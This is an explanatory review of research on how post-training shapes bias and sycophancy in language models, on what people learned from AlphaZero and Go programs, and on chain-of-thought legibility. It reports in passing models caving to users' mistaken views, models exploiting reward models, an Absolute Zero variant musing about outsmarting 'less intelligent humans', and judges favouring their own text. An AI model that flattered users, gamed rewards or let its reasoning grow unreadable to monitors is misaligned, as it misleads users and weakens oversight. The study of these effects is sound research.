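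In chat format, though, base models rarely answered correctly in the first place. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. In chat format, it then gave in to users at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. The examples had made the model behave like an assistant, and this brought out an existing tendency to give in that they had not demonstrated. Leaving out demonstrations that contain a bias would not have prevented this.

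Fine-tuning can also change social bias in ways the demonstrations do not obviously explain. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3 write short narratives about workers in 15 occupations without specifying their gender. After fine-tuning, the model made more of the workers women. Yet most of these occupations appear mainly with men in the fine-tuning data, and female words outnumber male ones by only 7.7% overall. The researchers consider that surplus too small to explain the shift.

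### What human ratings add

Human ratings can also introduce bias. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken view to a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training on such ratings strengthens the tendency to agree. Ratings are not the only source of that tendency, though. Gupta and colleagues tested six base models and their finished versions in plain text, and in four of the six pairs the finished version gave in significantly less often than the base model.

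Raters also favour familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model a rating as follows:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + noise

Here r_true is the real quality of an answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that a base model gives it, a measure of how typical its wording is. If α is positive, a rater scores the more predictable of two equally good answers higher. To estimate α, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which raters had scored correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. Some of this effect may reflect real quality, since predictable text can also be clearer, which a correctness score would miss.

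Training can magnify a small preference of this kind. In the usual objective, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, set out for several methods, β is the weight of the KL penalty. With the rating above as the reward and the base model as the reference, the best possible policy is:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model tells one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the split becomes 69% to 31%. If α is four times β, then γ is 5 and the split becomes 88% to 12%. When many answers are equally good, the finished model gives the most common one even more often than the base model did.

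This is a plausible reason chatbots are repetitive, but probably not the only one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes a similar collapse to training models to follow instructions. In its tests, models that should have chosen evenly among several options chose the same one more than 94% of the time.

Some distortions in users' votes have little to do with an answer's content. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing chatbots, warns that votes may reflect an answer's style, its opening words or how quickly it appeared.

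People may also behave differently because they know that an AI system will learn from them. At Washington University in St. Louis, Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool ran five experiments with about 200 to 300 participants each. Participants played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with neither getting anything if it is rejected. Those who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even when it cost them money, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. They kept doing so after learning that their choices no longer trained anything.

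The researchers did not ask participants why they made these choices, and Kool suggests that some may have followed an inclination to reject unfair offers. Whatever their reasons, a system trained on these choices would learn to play more fairly than people ordinarily do. Whether that is a distortion depends on whether its builders want it to reproduce what people do or what people think an AI should do.

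Human ratings and demonstrations can also suppress social bias or change its direction. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that models tuned to follow instructions favour female and Black job applicants and disadvantage applicants with disabilities, and that base models do so much less. It also reports that such tuning often reduces explicit bias but leaves implicit bias in place. For example, models showed little prejudice when a prompt stated a person's race, but a good deal when the person's use of African American English implied it. Removing human labels would remove this partial correction as well as the errors the labels introduce.

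### What a check on the answer leaves alone

The formula for typicality bias also suggests that when a verifiable reward replaces the ratings, the policy should keep the relative proportions of correct answers from π_ref, the model it started from. There is no rater, so α is zero and γ is 1. All correct answers earn the same reward, so r_true doesn't favor one over another.

Suppose a maths problem describes a nurse's shifts, and the starting model writes "she" in 90% of its correct solutions and "he" in 10%. Every correct solution receives a reward of 1, so in theory the split is still 90% to 10% after training. The reward would change the split only if solutions with one pronoun were wrong more often. Training with a verifiable reward should therefore correct errors that affect the result of the check and leave other biases roughly unchanged.

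Real training departs from this ideal because it stops before reaching the best possible policy, and some developers omit the KL penalty. The algorithm can also introduce a bias that didn't come from people. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to one question and rewards each according to how it compares with the rest. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that GRPO makes answers longer, especially wrong ones. The original version spreads each answer's reward or penalty over its length, so each word of a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than each word of a short wrong one.

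GRPO can also fail to remove a preference that a model already has. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned models on opinion survey answers from two groups, such as supporters of the two main American parties, and varied each group's share. They then trained the models further with different methods. The models usually became more one-sided than their data, though least so when training ended with GRPO. But for some models that began with a strong preference, no mixture of opinions made them balanced when their training included GRPO.

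This may be because GRPO learns from differences between sampled answers. If nearly all the samples agree, their rewards barely differ and the model learns little. KataGo's self-play had a similar problem with rings of stones. However, Liu and colleagues rewarded agreement with human opinions, so their experiment tests the algorithm rather than the effect of removing human data.

### Tests of verifiable rewards

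Several studies from 2026 measured bias before and after a stage of training on verifiable rewards. The table shows two that used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. Gadhia and colleagues compared the model's odds of making a worker female with the base model's. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, and counted the prompts that got the same answer in more than 65% of 30 replies.

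| Measure | Base model | After demonstrations | After DPO | After verifiable rewards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of making a worker female, relative to the base model | 1 | 2.31 | 2.77 | 3.14 | Gadhia and colleagues |
| Prompts with one dominant answer | 17.8% | 35.8% | 46.2% | 51.5% | Vo and colleagues |

Both figures rise at every stage, and the last stage adds less than the demonstrations did. If the base model had made half of a group of workers female, the odds in the table would correspond to 70%, 73% and 76% women after the three later stages. The model's share of women was already above the real share in the American workforce for all but the most male-dominated occupations, so this is a social bias if the workforce is the standard. The differences between occupations remained stereotyped at every stage.

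The comparison with the base model needs some caution because the researchers had to phrase its prompt differently. The base model continued a first-person description, while the later versions followed an instruction. The last two stages used the same prompt, and the odds rose by about 13% between them.

Vo and colleagues' study of repetition is informative about inheritance, although repetition is not a social bias and is a cognitive bias only in a loose sense. They asked the same questions again in everyday settings, such as which butterfly to put on a birthday invitation. One answer stayed dominant across settings for 9.8% of prompts in the base model and 12.6% in the final model, so most of these preferences were probably there from the start. Almost all the growth was in preferences that disappeared when the setting changed. The fine-tuned model's most persistent preferences matched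 the base model's favourite answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for its least persistent.

The evidence is most consistent for cognitive bias. Gupta and colleagues compared Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 models before and after the final training stage and measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer it pointed to. The cue's effect grew in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of those increases were statistically significant. The exception was the largest model, Tulu-3-70B, but its final stage had changed the network 45 times less than the smaller model's did.

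To find the cause, Gupta and colleagues took two smaller models and swapped attention patterns between the versions from before and after the final training stage, in six middle layers only. When the user suggested an answer, the swap moved each version's behaviour between 61% and 73% of the way to the other's. The final stage had apparently changed how strongly the models attended to parts of the prompt. Gupta and colleagues do not show why rewarding correct answers would do this. Perhaps a model trained on problems that depend on small details in the prompt learns to give weight to everything in it, including a bad hint.

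When Tulu-3-8B reasoned before answering, its caving rate fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. A model can recalculate a sum and ignore the hint, but it has no similar way to check a fact it only partly recalls.

In another comparison, how strongly a bias appeared depended on the content of the training data. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested two OLMo models for a bias towards harmless options. In the chat model, the bias appeared at the DPO stage, and training with verifiable rewards left it unchanged or increased it, depending on the test format. The bias hardly appeared in the reasoning model, which went through the same kinds of training stage. The chat model's DPO data was based on rankings of assistant behaviour, and the reasoning model's on rankings of reasoning quality.

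Studies conflict on whether reasoning makes language models more socially biased. Many use BBQ, a benchmark in which some questions do not contain enough information to answer. For example, a model might read about a grandfather and a grandson and be asked who was bad with computers, when the correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 variants with ordinary instruction-tuned models on BBQ and warned that reasoning steps can amplify bias. But in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), a DeepSeek-R1 variant answered 84.3% of these ambiguous questions correctly when it reasoned and 26.1% when it did not. Its average bias score was also lower with reasoning (6.6 versus 13.1).

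These variants are smaller models that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, so they did not train on verifiable rewards themselves. They also did not train with reasoning turned off, which may explain part of the low accuracy.

The stage-by-stage results do not support the idea that verifiable rewards correct a model's biases, and they suggest that cue-following gets somewhat worse. They do not show what would happen without human labels, because all of these models were trained on demonstrations and preference pairs before the rewards were introduced. A better test would train one copy of a base model with only verifiable rewards and another with the usual stages, then compare their biases.

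People can also choose a reward that targets bias directly. *BiasGRPO* (2026) used GRPO with a reward model that scores answers for bias. Bias fell on most benchmarks, although another method did better on BBQ. To build such a reward, somebody has to decide what counts as biased.

### Models that write their own tasks

Even with verifiable rewards, people normally supply the problems and the answer keys. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) does not use human-written problems or answers. Instead, one language model writes small programming tasks and then attempts them. It might have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. A computer checks the answer by running the code.

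The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with small penalties for bad formatting. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate s over several attempts. It is 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and 1 − s otherwise. With eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.125 for a task solved seven times. The proposer therefore learns to write tasks that are hard but possible, and the tasks become harder as the solver improves.

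*R-Zero* (Huang et al., 2025) starts with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes questions, mostly in mathematics, and a solver. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key, with no computer check. If p is the share of attempts that gave this answer, the main part of the challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|. This is highest, at 1, when half the attempts give that answer, and zero when all of them do. A penalty also discourages the challenger from repeating itself.

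Like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, both systems begin with a base model trained on human text, which affects the proposer's questions as well as the solver's answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that DeepSeek's base model already reconsidered its own reasoning before any reinforcement learning, though many people had credited this behaviour to the rewards. Biases can persist in the same way. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama-based version of their system wrote about outsmarting "less intelligent humans" while working on programming tasks. Nothing in the reward refers to people, so the idea most likely came from pre-training.

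Programming tasks also rarely reveal a model's social biases, and training on them does not reward the model for losing those biases. The main evaluations of both systems cover mathematics, coding and general reasoning, so they provide no evidence that such systems treat people more fairly.

Training in R-Zero can also make the solver's mistakes more frequent. If the solver gives the same wrong answer in six attempts out of ten, R-Zero treats that answer as correct. Huang and colleagues found that the answers R-Zero treated as correct became less accurate as the questions got harder. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because it checks predictions by running the program. Some later systems instead give the task-writer an outside source. In *SPICE* (2025), from Meta, the task-writer draws its questions and answers from a collection of documents, which brings human text back into training.

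### When an AI judge replaces the human one

A program can't check the answers to most questions people ask a chatbot, so developers who want to avoid human raters often use another language model as the judge. This is already common in the models described above. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated most of the answers in Tulu-3's preference pairs. Some effects of the DPO stage may therefore come from an AI's preferences and only indirectly from people's.

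*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described several biases in language models used as judges, which researchers still test for. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Two weaker judges usually preferred answers that the researchers had padded by rewording the same points. Some judges also seemed to favour their own answers, though the researchers had too little data to be sure. These models are old, so the figures may not hold for current judges.

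*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found stronger evidence of self-preference. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. This may be related to typicality bias, since a model's own wording is wording to which it assigns high probability. If so, using an AI judge instead of human raters would replace a preference for text that is familiar to people with a preference for text that is familiar to the model.

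Reward models are also AI judges, and many learned from human ratings. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found social stereotypes in every reward model it studied, though the stereotypes differed between models. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), 12 of 16 reward models gave higher scores to sentences with gender stereotypes, and 12 did so for occupational stereotypes. None significantly favoured the reverse. On race, seven models favoured the stereotype and seven favoured the opposite.

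The seven reward models that favoured the opposite also ranked highest on RewardBench, a standard test. A developer who picks a reward model by its ranking would therefore probably avoid the racial stereotypes, but could still train a chatbot to prefer the gender stereotypes.

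## Can people understand what self-taught game systems have learned?

Researchers have tried to understand self-taught chess and Go programs by studying their moves and looking inside their networks. Much of what they found was familiar. Strong players also seem able to learn some of the unfamiliar part from examples, although nobody has fully put it into words.

Mok Jin-seok, who directed South Korea's national Go team when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in 2017, said after watching a few games that it "plays more like a human than its predecessors". This may seem surprising, because those predecessors had started from human games. His opinion is weak evidence, though, because it was based on so few games and because he had, by his own account, become used to AlphaGo, which had at first seemed to him almost like an alien opponent.

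### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, has a similar training loop and learned chess and shogi as well as Go. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in its network. Their team included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007.

Their main tool was the linear probe, which tests whether a particular piece of information is easy to read from a network. When the network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. The probe multiplies each one by its own weight and adds up the results:

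g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + … + b

The researchers choose a concept that a computer can calculate, such as how many more pawns one player has than the other. Without changing the network, they adjust the probe's weights and the constant b until g is as close as possible to the right number across many positions. They then test the probe on new positions. If it still predicts the pawn difference well, the layer contains that information in a form that simple addition can extract.

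McGrath and colleagues took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with human-written formulas for ideas such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They programmed another 116 themselves. They trained each probe on between 50,000 and 100,000 positions from a database of human games.

A probe might succeed only because a concept is easy to calculate from the board, or because a large network contains so many numbers to combine. The researchers therefore ran the same probes on the raw description of the board and on a network with random settings. These probes did poorly for many concepts, so the success of probes on the trained network for those concepts must come from what the network learned.

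The probes recovered many human concepts at least in part, including whether a player is in check and Stockfish's overall score for a position. For many of these concepts, accuracy stayed low until about step 32,000 of the million in training, then rose quickly.

The researchers also tested how well human concepts predicted AlphaZero's forecast of the result. Material (the value of the pieces) and space began to matter after about 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000, and their influence grew substantially from 32,000. When the researchers used only piece counts to predict the forecast, the relative values of the pieces settled near those in chess books by about 128,000 steps.

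Kramnik reached a similar account before seeing these results, by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to better evaluation of material. The version from 64,000 steps then beat the 32,000-step one 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss, mainly because it evaluated king safety better. His analysis of the moves and the probing of the network therefore showed AlphaZero learning these ideas in the same order. This is good evidence that people can understand the basics of its chess in both senses of interpretability.

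Human chess players widened their choice of first move over the centuries, while AlphaZero narrowed its choice as it trained. Nearly all recorded games from 1400 to 1800 begin with the same move. AlphaZero started by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety with entropy, which is higher when a player spreads its choices more widely. Expressed as a number of equally likely first moves, human variety grew from about 1.3 to 3.7 by the end of the twentieth century, and AlphaZero's fell from 20 to about seven. The comparison is loose, because the human records come mostly from fairly strong players and AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

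Separate training runs also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, many players now regard two replies by Black as equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random settings. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave nearly as much to the alternative. A person who studied only one run could easily mistake an accident of training for a discovery about chess. The results also show that a system can develop arbitrary preferences without copying anyone.

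### What a probe cannot show

Information can be present in a network without affecting its decisions. McGrath and colleagues could read Stockfish's concept of imbalance, which concerns the mix of pieces each side has, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the end of the network's main part. Imbalance also had almost no influence on the forecast of the game's result. Their probes show only correlation, because they did not alter the activations to see whether AlphaZero's moves changed.

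A probe also finds only the concepts that researchers think to look for. In the finished network, the probes' accuracy usually rose through the first half of the main part and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers are used either to choose moves or to calculate something not on their list of concepts. They also tried an automatic method that searches the activations for recurring patterns without such a list, but most of the patterns it found in the later layers remain unexplained.

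In some cases, the match with human concepts weakened as AlphaZero improved. For example, its representation of threats at first became more like Stockfish's formula and then less like it. Perhaps AlphaZero had developed a better way to judge threats, but the probe results don't show whether its concept was better or just different.

Among the probes' largest errors were 12 positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was much too favourable to White. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to include such captures, because its search handles them separately. The researchers suspect that AlphaZero's network looks slightly ahead by itself. If so, part of the mismatch came from how the two programs divide the work between evaluation and search, and had little to do with the chess concepts they use.

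### Searching for concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that a list of human concepts would miss. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the network's activations, a vector with one number for each activation. Without using any human labels, they search for vectors that help explain AlphaZero's plans.

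The researchers first decided where in the network to look. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network and compared the activations with those for positions from grandmasters' games. For each set, they calculated the rank, the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If one activation is always twice another, for instance, the two contribute only one direction. At layer 19, the last layer in the main part of the network, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games.

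This difference of about 5% suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. Greater variety on the board doesn't seem to be the cause, since the raw positions had almost the same rank (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for people). But the rank counts every independent direction, whether or not it means anything in chess. The network had also trained only on AlphaZero's games, so it may make finer distinctions among positions of that kind. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison with a network trained on human games and seeing whether the difference reverses.

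To find the concepts themselves, the researchers used the search that AlphaZero runs before each move. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one from the same search. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those at the same step of the worse line. The method then solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

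The product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position, and the constraint requires it to be at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the worse one. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v. Minimising it makes most of them zero, so that the concept depends on few activations. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so in practice the method has to exclude it.)

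Suppose one activation is 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 over three steps of the preferred line but stays below 0.3 in the other line. A vector that picks out only this activation satisfies all three constraints. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branched off later, to reduce the chance of finding a meaningless vector.

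To focus on ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The stronger version was only 75 Elo points ahead, which means it would score about 61% against the weaker one.

The method produced many vectors that represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether another network could learn each concept. They collected more positions in which the vector satisfied the same constraints. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same top move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained it on some of the positions to match the finished version's move probabilities, using KL divergence as the penalty, and then tested it on positions it had not seen.

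Students trained on examples of a concept improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, even when the test also used random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of examples could improve a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

A second filter tested whether the concepts were new. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions they used. This removed a further 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

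Neither filter shows whether the concepts are new to people or whether people can learn them. A strong player may know an idea that rarely appears in recorded games. The student network had the same design as its teacher and had already gone through part of the same training, so it had a large advantage over a human student.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues therefore gave examples of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves for the same puzzles. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

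The researchers did not tell the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together or explain the moves in words. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting a puzzle twice if it was shown again with its solution.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

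All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to a little under half. For the fourth grandmaster, the published paper gives a score of 7 of 15 in the last phase but lists a gain of only six percentage points, which fits 7 of 16, or 44%. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also gives 44%.

In one example from the first phase, White has to decide where to put a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then goes to e3 anyway, but the pawn's advance has weakened the area where Black's king will soon stand, so the apparently wasted move helps White.

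The weakness matters four moves later. In the line that AlphaZero calculated, White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. Yet White stands better because Black's king is exposed, and according to Schut and colleagues, White would be losing if the pawn had not moved. Chess players already know how to provoke weaknesses and how to sacrifice a queen. AlphaZero's plan is surprising because it uses a move to provoke a small weakness so that a queen sacrifice will work later, even though the sacrifice leads to no immediate checkmate or recovery of material.

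The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's moves, and solved two of four new puzzles afterwards. In another puzzle for the same concept, White rearranges several pieces and later gives up a pawn that shelters White's king. The grandmaster called the first move of this plan useful but the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. They tried to clarify this by measuring how the concept related to known ones. It was positively linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links fit the plans in the puzzles but could also describe much of chess.

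If the grandmaster did learn the concept, a person can learn to use a concept that neither they nor the researchers can define. This practical understanding could help a player find good moves, but it would not help much with predicting when AlphaZero would make a mistake.

### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

With 12 puzzles in each phase, luck can noticeably affect the results. A player who learns nothing and always has a one-in-three chance of solving a puzzle would still solve at least two more puzzles in the last phase than in the first about a quarter of the time. If all four grandmasters were like this, they would all score higher in the last phase than in the first only about 3% of the time. Luck alone is therefore a weak explanation for the overall result, although it could account for any of the smaller gains.

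The results for individual concepts were less consistent. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (how much the average is likely to vary by chance) of 0.12. That error seems too small, because the counts imply at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much narrower margin.

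The study also had no control group. Seeing a dozen strange solutions might have taught the grandmasters only that strange moves tended to be right. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players are probably less susceptible to such a hint because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. A second group of grandmasters could have tested this by studying AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions and then taking the same final test. The researchers made this kind of comparison only for the student networks.

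The final puzzles also differed from the first ones, because the grandmasters could have remembered the answers to repeated puzzles. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two phases at random, which prevents deliberate imbalance, but with so few puzzles one set could still have been easier.

Finally, a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as playing better chess. A grandmaster who found a different move of equal value would get no credit. The Ruy Lopez results make this a real concern, since two copies of AlphaZero could choose different moves in that opening, and each would be scored as wrong against the other. The researchers have not released the grandmasters' individual answers, for privacy reasons, so nobody outside the team can check how good the rejected moves were.

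Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and want a larger study. The result suggests that people can learn at least some of what a self-taught system has learned beyond existing human knowledge. But all the participants were among the best players in the world, and the concepts they saw had already passed a test of whether another network could learn them. The result gives no reason to expect ordinary players to learn the same concepts, or experts to learn the ones that were filtered out.

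### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have learned from programs on a much larger scale. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver recalls move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Go players learn to use a move called a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board. AlphaGo played one on the fifth line, and some people thought its operator had made a mistake. Silver says the idea is now "part of Go knowledge".

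The version of AlphaGo that played move 37 first learned from human games, so the move doesn't show what people can learn from a wholly self-taught system. Silver's other example comes from such a system, AlphaGo Zero. He says that players have studied its new corner sequences and that these have become normal in top-level games. Silver helped to build both programs, though, and players can adopt a sequence without understanding why it works.

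Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, measured whether players' decisions improved. They collected about 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. For each one, they had a Go program choose its own move in the same position, and then calculated the "Human-AI Gap":

gap = V(after the program's move) − V(after the player's move)

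V is roughly the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program's move would give the player a 55% chance and the player's own move would give 51%, the gap is four percentage points. If the two moves are the same, the gap is zero. Unlike the scoring in the grandmaster study, this measure gives partial credit for a move that is nearly as good as the program's.

The average gap was 3.49 points, but half of all moves lost less than 1.7 points, so a minority of bad moves accounted for much of the loss. The gap was small at the start of games, grew as the fighting became more complicated, and shrank again towards the end. Shin and colleagues suggest it shrank because fewer moves remained to choose from.

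The researchers compared three periods. The first ended in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In the second, players could study the moves in AlphaGo's games. The third began in October 2017, when open-source programs such as Leela Zero became available. These let a player try any move in any position and see the program's likely reply, its plan and its estimate of each side's chances of winning.

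Shin and colleagues conclude that players' decisions improved after they could observe the programs' "reasoning processes". Seeing AlphaGo's moves alone may not have meaningfully improved them. If this is right, experts cannot learn enough from a superhuman program's games alone and also need a way to query it.

The timing supports this explanation but does not prove it. Only one of the two sources, AlphaGo, was available for the first 19 months, and the last period ran for another 29 months, so players may have needed more time to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. The study also had no comparable group of professionals without access to the new programs.

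"Reasoning" also overstates what players could see. The programs showed numbers and sequences of moves but didn't give reasons in words. A player could improve by trying a move, seeing the estimated chance of winning fall, and avoiding similar moves in future, without ever knowing why the move was bad. This resembles the programs' own learning by trial and error.

The gap depends only on the moves, so it cannot show whether a player understood them or copied them. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this in a second study, where they use the same measure to detect a professional who had cheated with a program's help. A player who copied every move would have a gap of zero, and so would one who fully understood the program. The measure also relies on the program's judgement being correct, so players who adopted one of its mistakes would appear to improve.

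A better test of understanding would use positions that look familiar but contain a small change that makes the program's usual move fail. A player who had only memorised the move would still choose it, while one who understood its purpose might notice the change.

Shin Jin-seo's 2026 match against KataGo was a less controlled test of the same thing. He might have followed KataGo's long corner sequence from memory, but he must have worked out many of his moves at the board in the two handicap games he won.

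## Does rewarding only correct answers make a model's written reasoning harder to read?

Unlike Go and chess programs, language models trained on verifiable rewards usually write a chain of thought, which people can try to read. When developers reward only the answer, this text often becomes harder to follow, though how much harder varies a great deal. Developers have found ways to keep the text readable, usually with some loss of accuracy.

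These findings are about legibility, and most of them are not evidence about faithfulness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also separates legibility from coverage, which is whether the text includes every important step. Under its scoring rules, reasoning in a different language from the user's question scores 0 out of 4 for legibility, but it can still get full marks for coverage if an expert who translates it finds every important step.

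### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's researchers left out human examples of reasoning because, they argue in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), such examples introduce "cognitive biases" and cap a model's performance. They add that human solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that learns from them may not learn to do either.

The researchers began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had completed only pre-training. They used a short template to instruct it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers properly. They did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen language models learn to exploit such models.

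Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students. The model also wrote much more before answering, eventually thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) for some problems. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

These scores only partly support the claim about a cap on performance. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base but learned from demonstrations, scored 39.2% on the same competition, but it had not gone through the same reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was also pre-trained on a lot of human mathematics, and the researchers found that some web pages in its training data contained answers by OpenAI's models. The scores do not test the claim about cognitive biases, which a model can also inherit from pre-training.

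Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's reasoning had "poor readability" and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. They suggest that the mixing came from the base model, which had learned mostly from text in those two languages. A reader who knows both could still follow some of the mixed reasoning.

Some of the reasoning was easy to read. In one example from partway through training, the model solves an equation with nested square roots in ordinary English that anyone who remembers school algebra could follow. It then interrupts itself to write, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

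### Why the reward leaves the writing free

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, the method that samples several answers to a question and compares their rewards. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer received an advantage:

A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are calculated from all 16 rewards. Training makes the answer and the reasoning before it more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative.

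Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 are well formatted. The format reward is the same for every answer, so subtracting the mean removes it. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. A correct answer gets the same +1.73 whether it follows a clear derivation or a page of mixed English and Chinese.

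The writing can still change. Suppose 5 of the 16 answers mix languages, the other 11 are in plain English, and each group contains 2 correct answers. The advantages of the mixed answers add up to +1.73 and those of the English answers to −1.73. Training on this question would therefore tend to make mixing more common, although the reward does not depend on language. With one question, this could be luck, and other questions might cancel it out. But if mixing languages helped the model answer correctly, or tended to accompany something that did, it would keep becoming more common.

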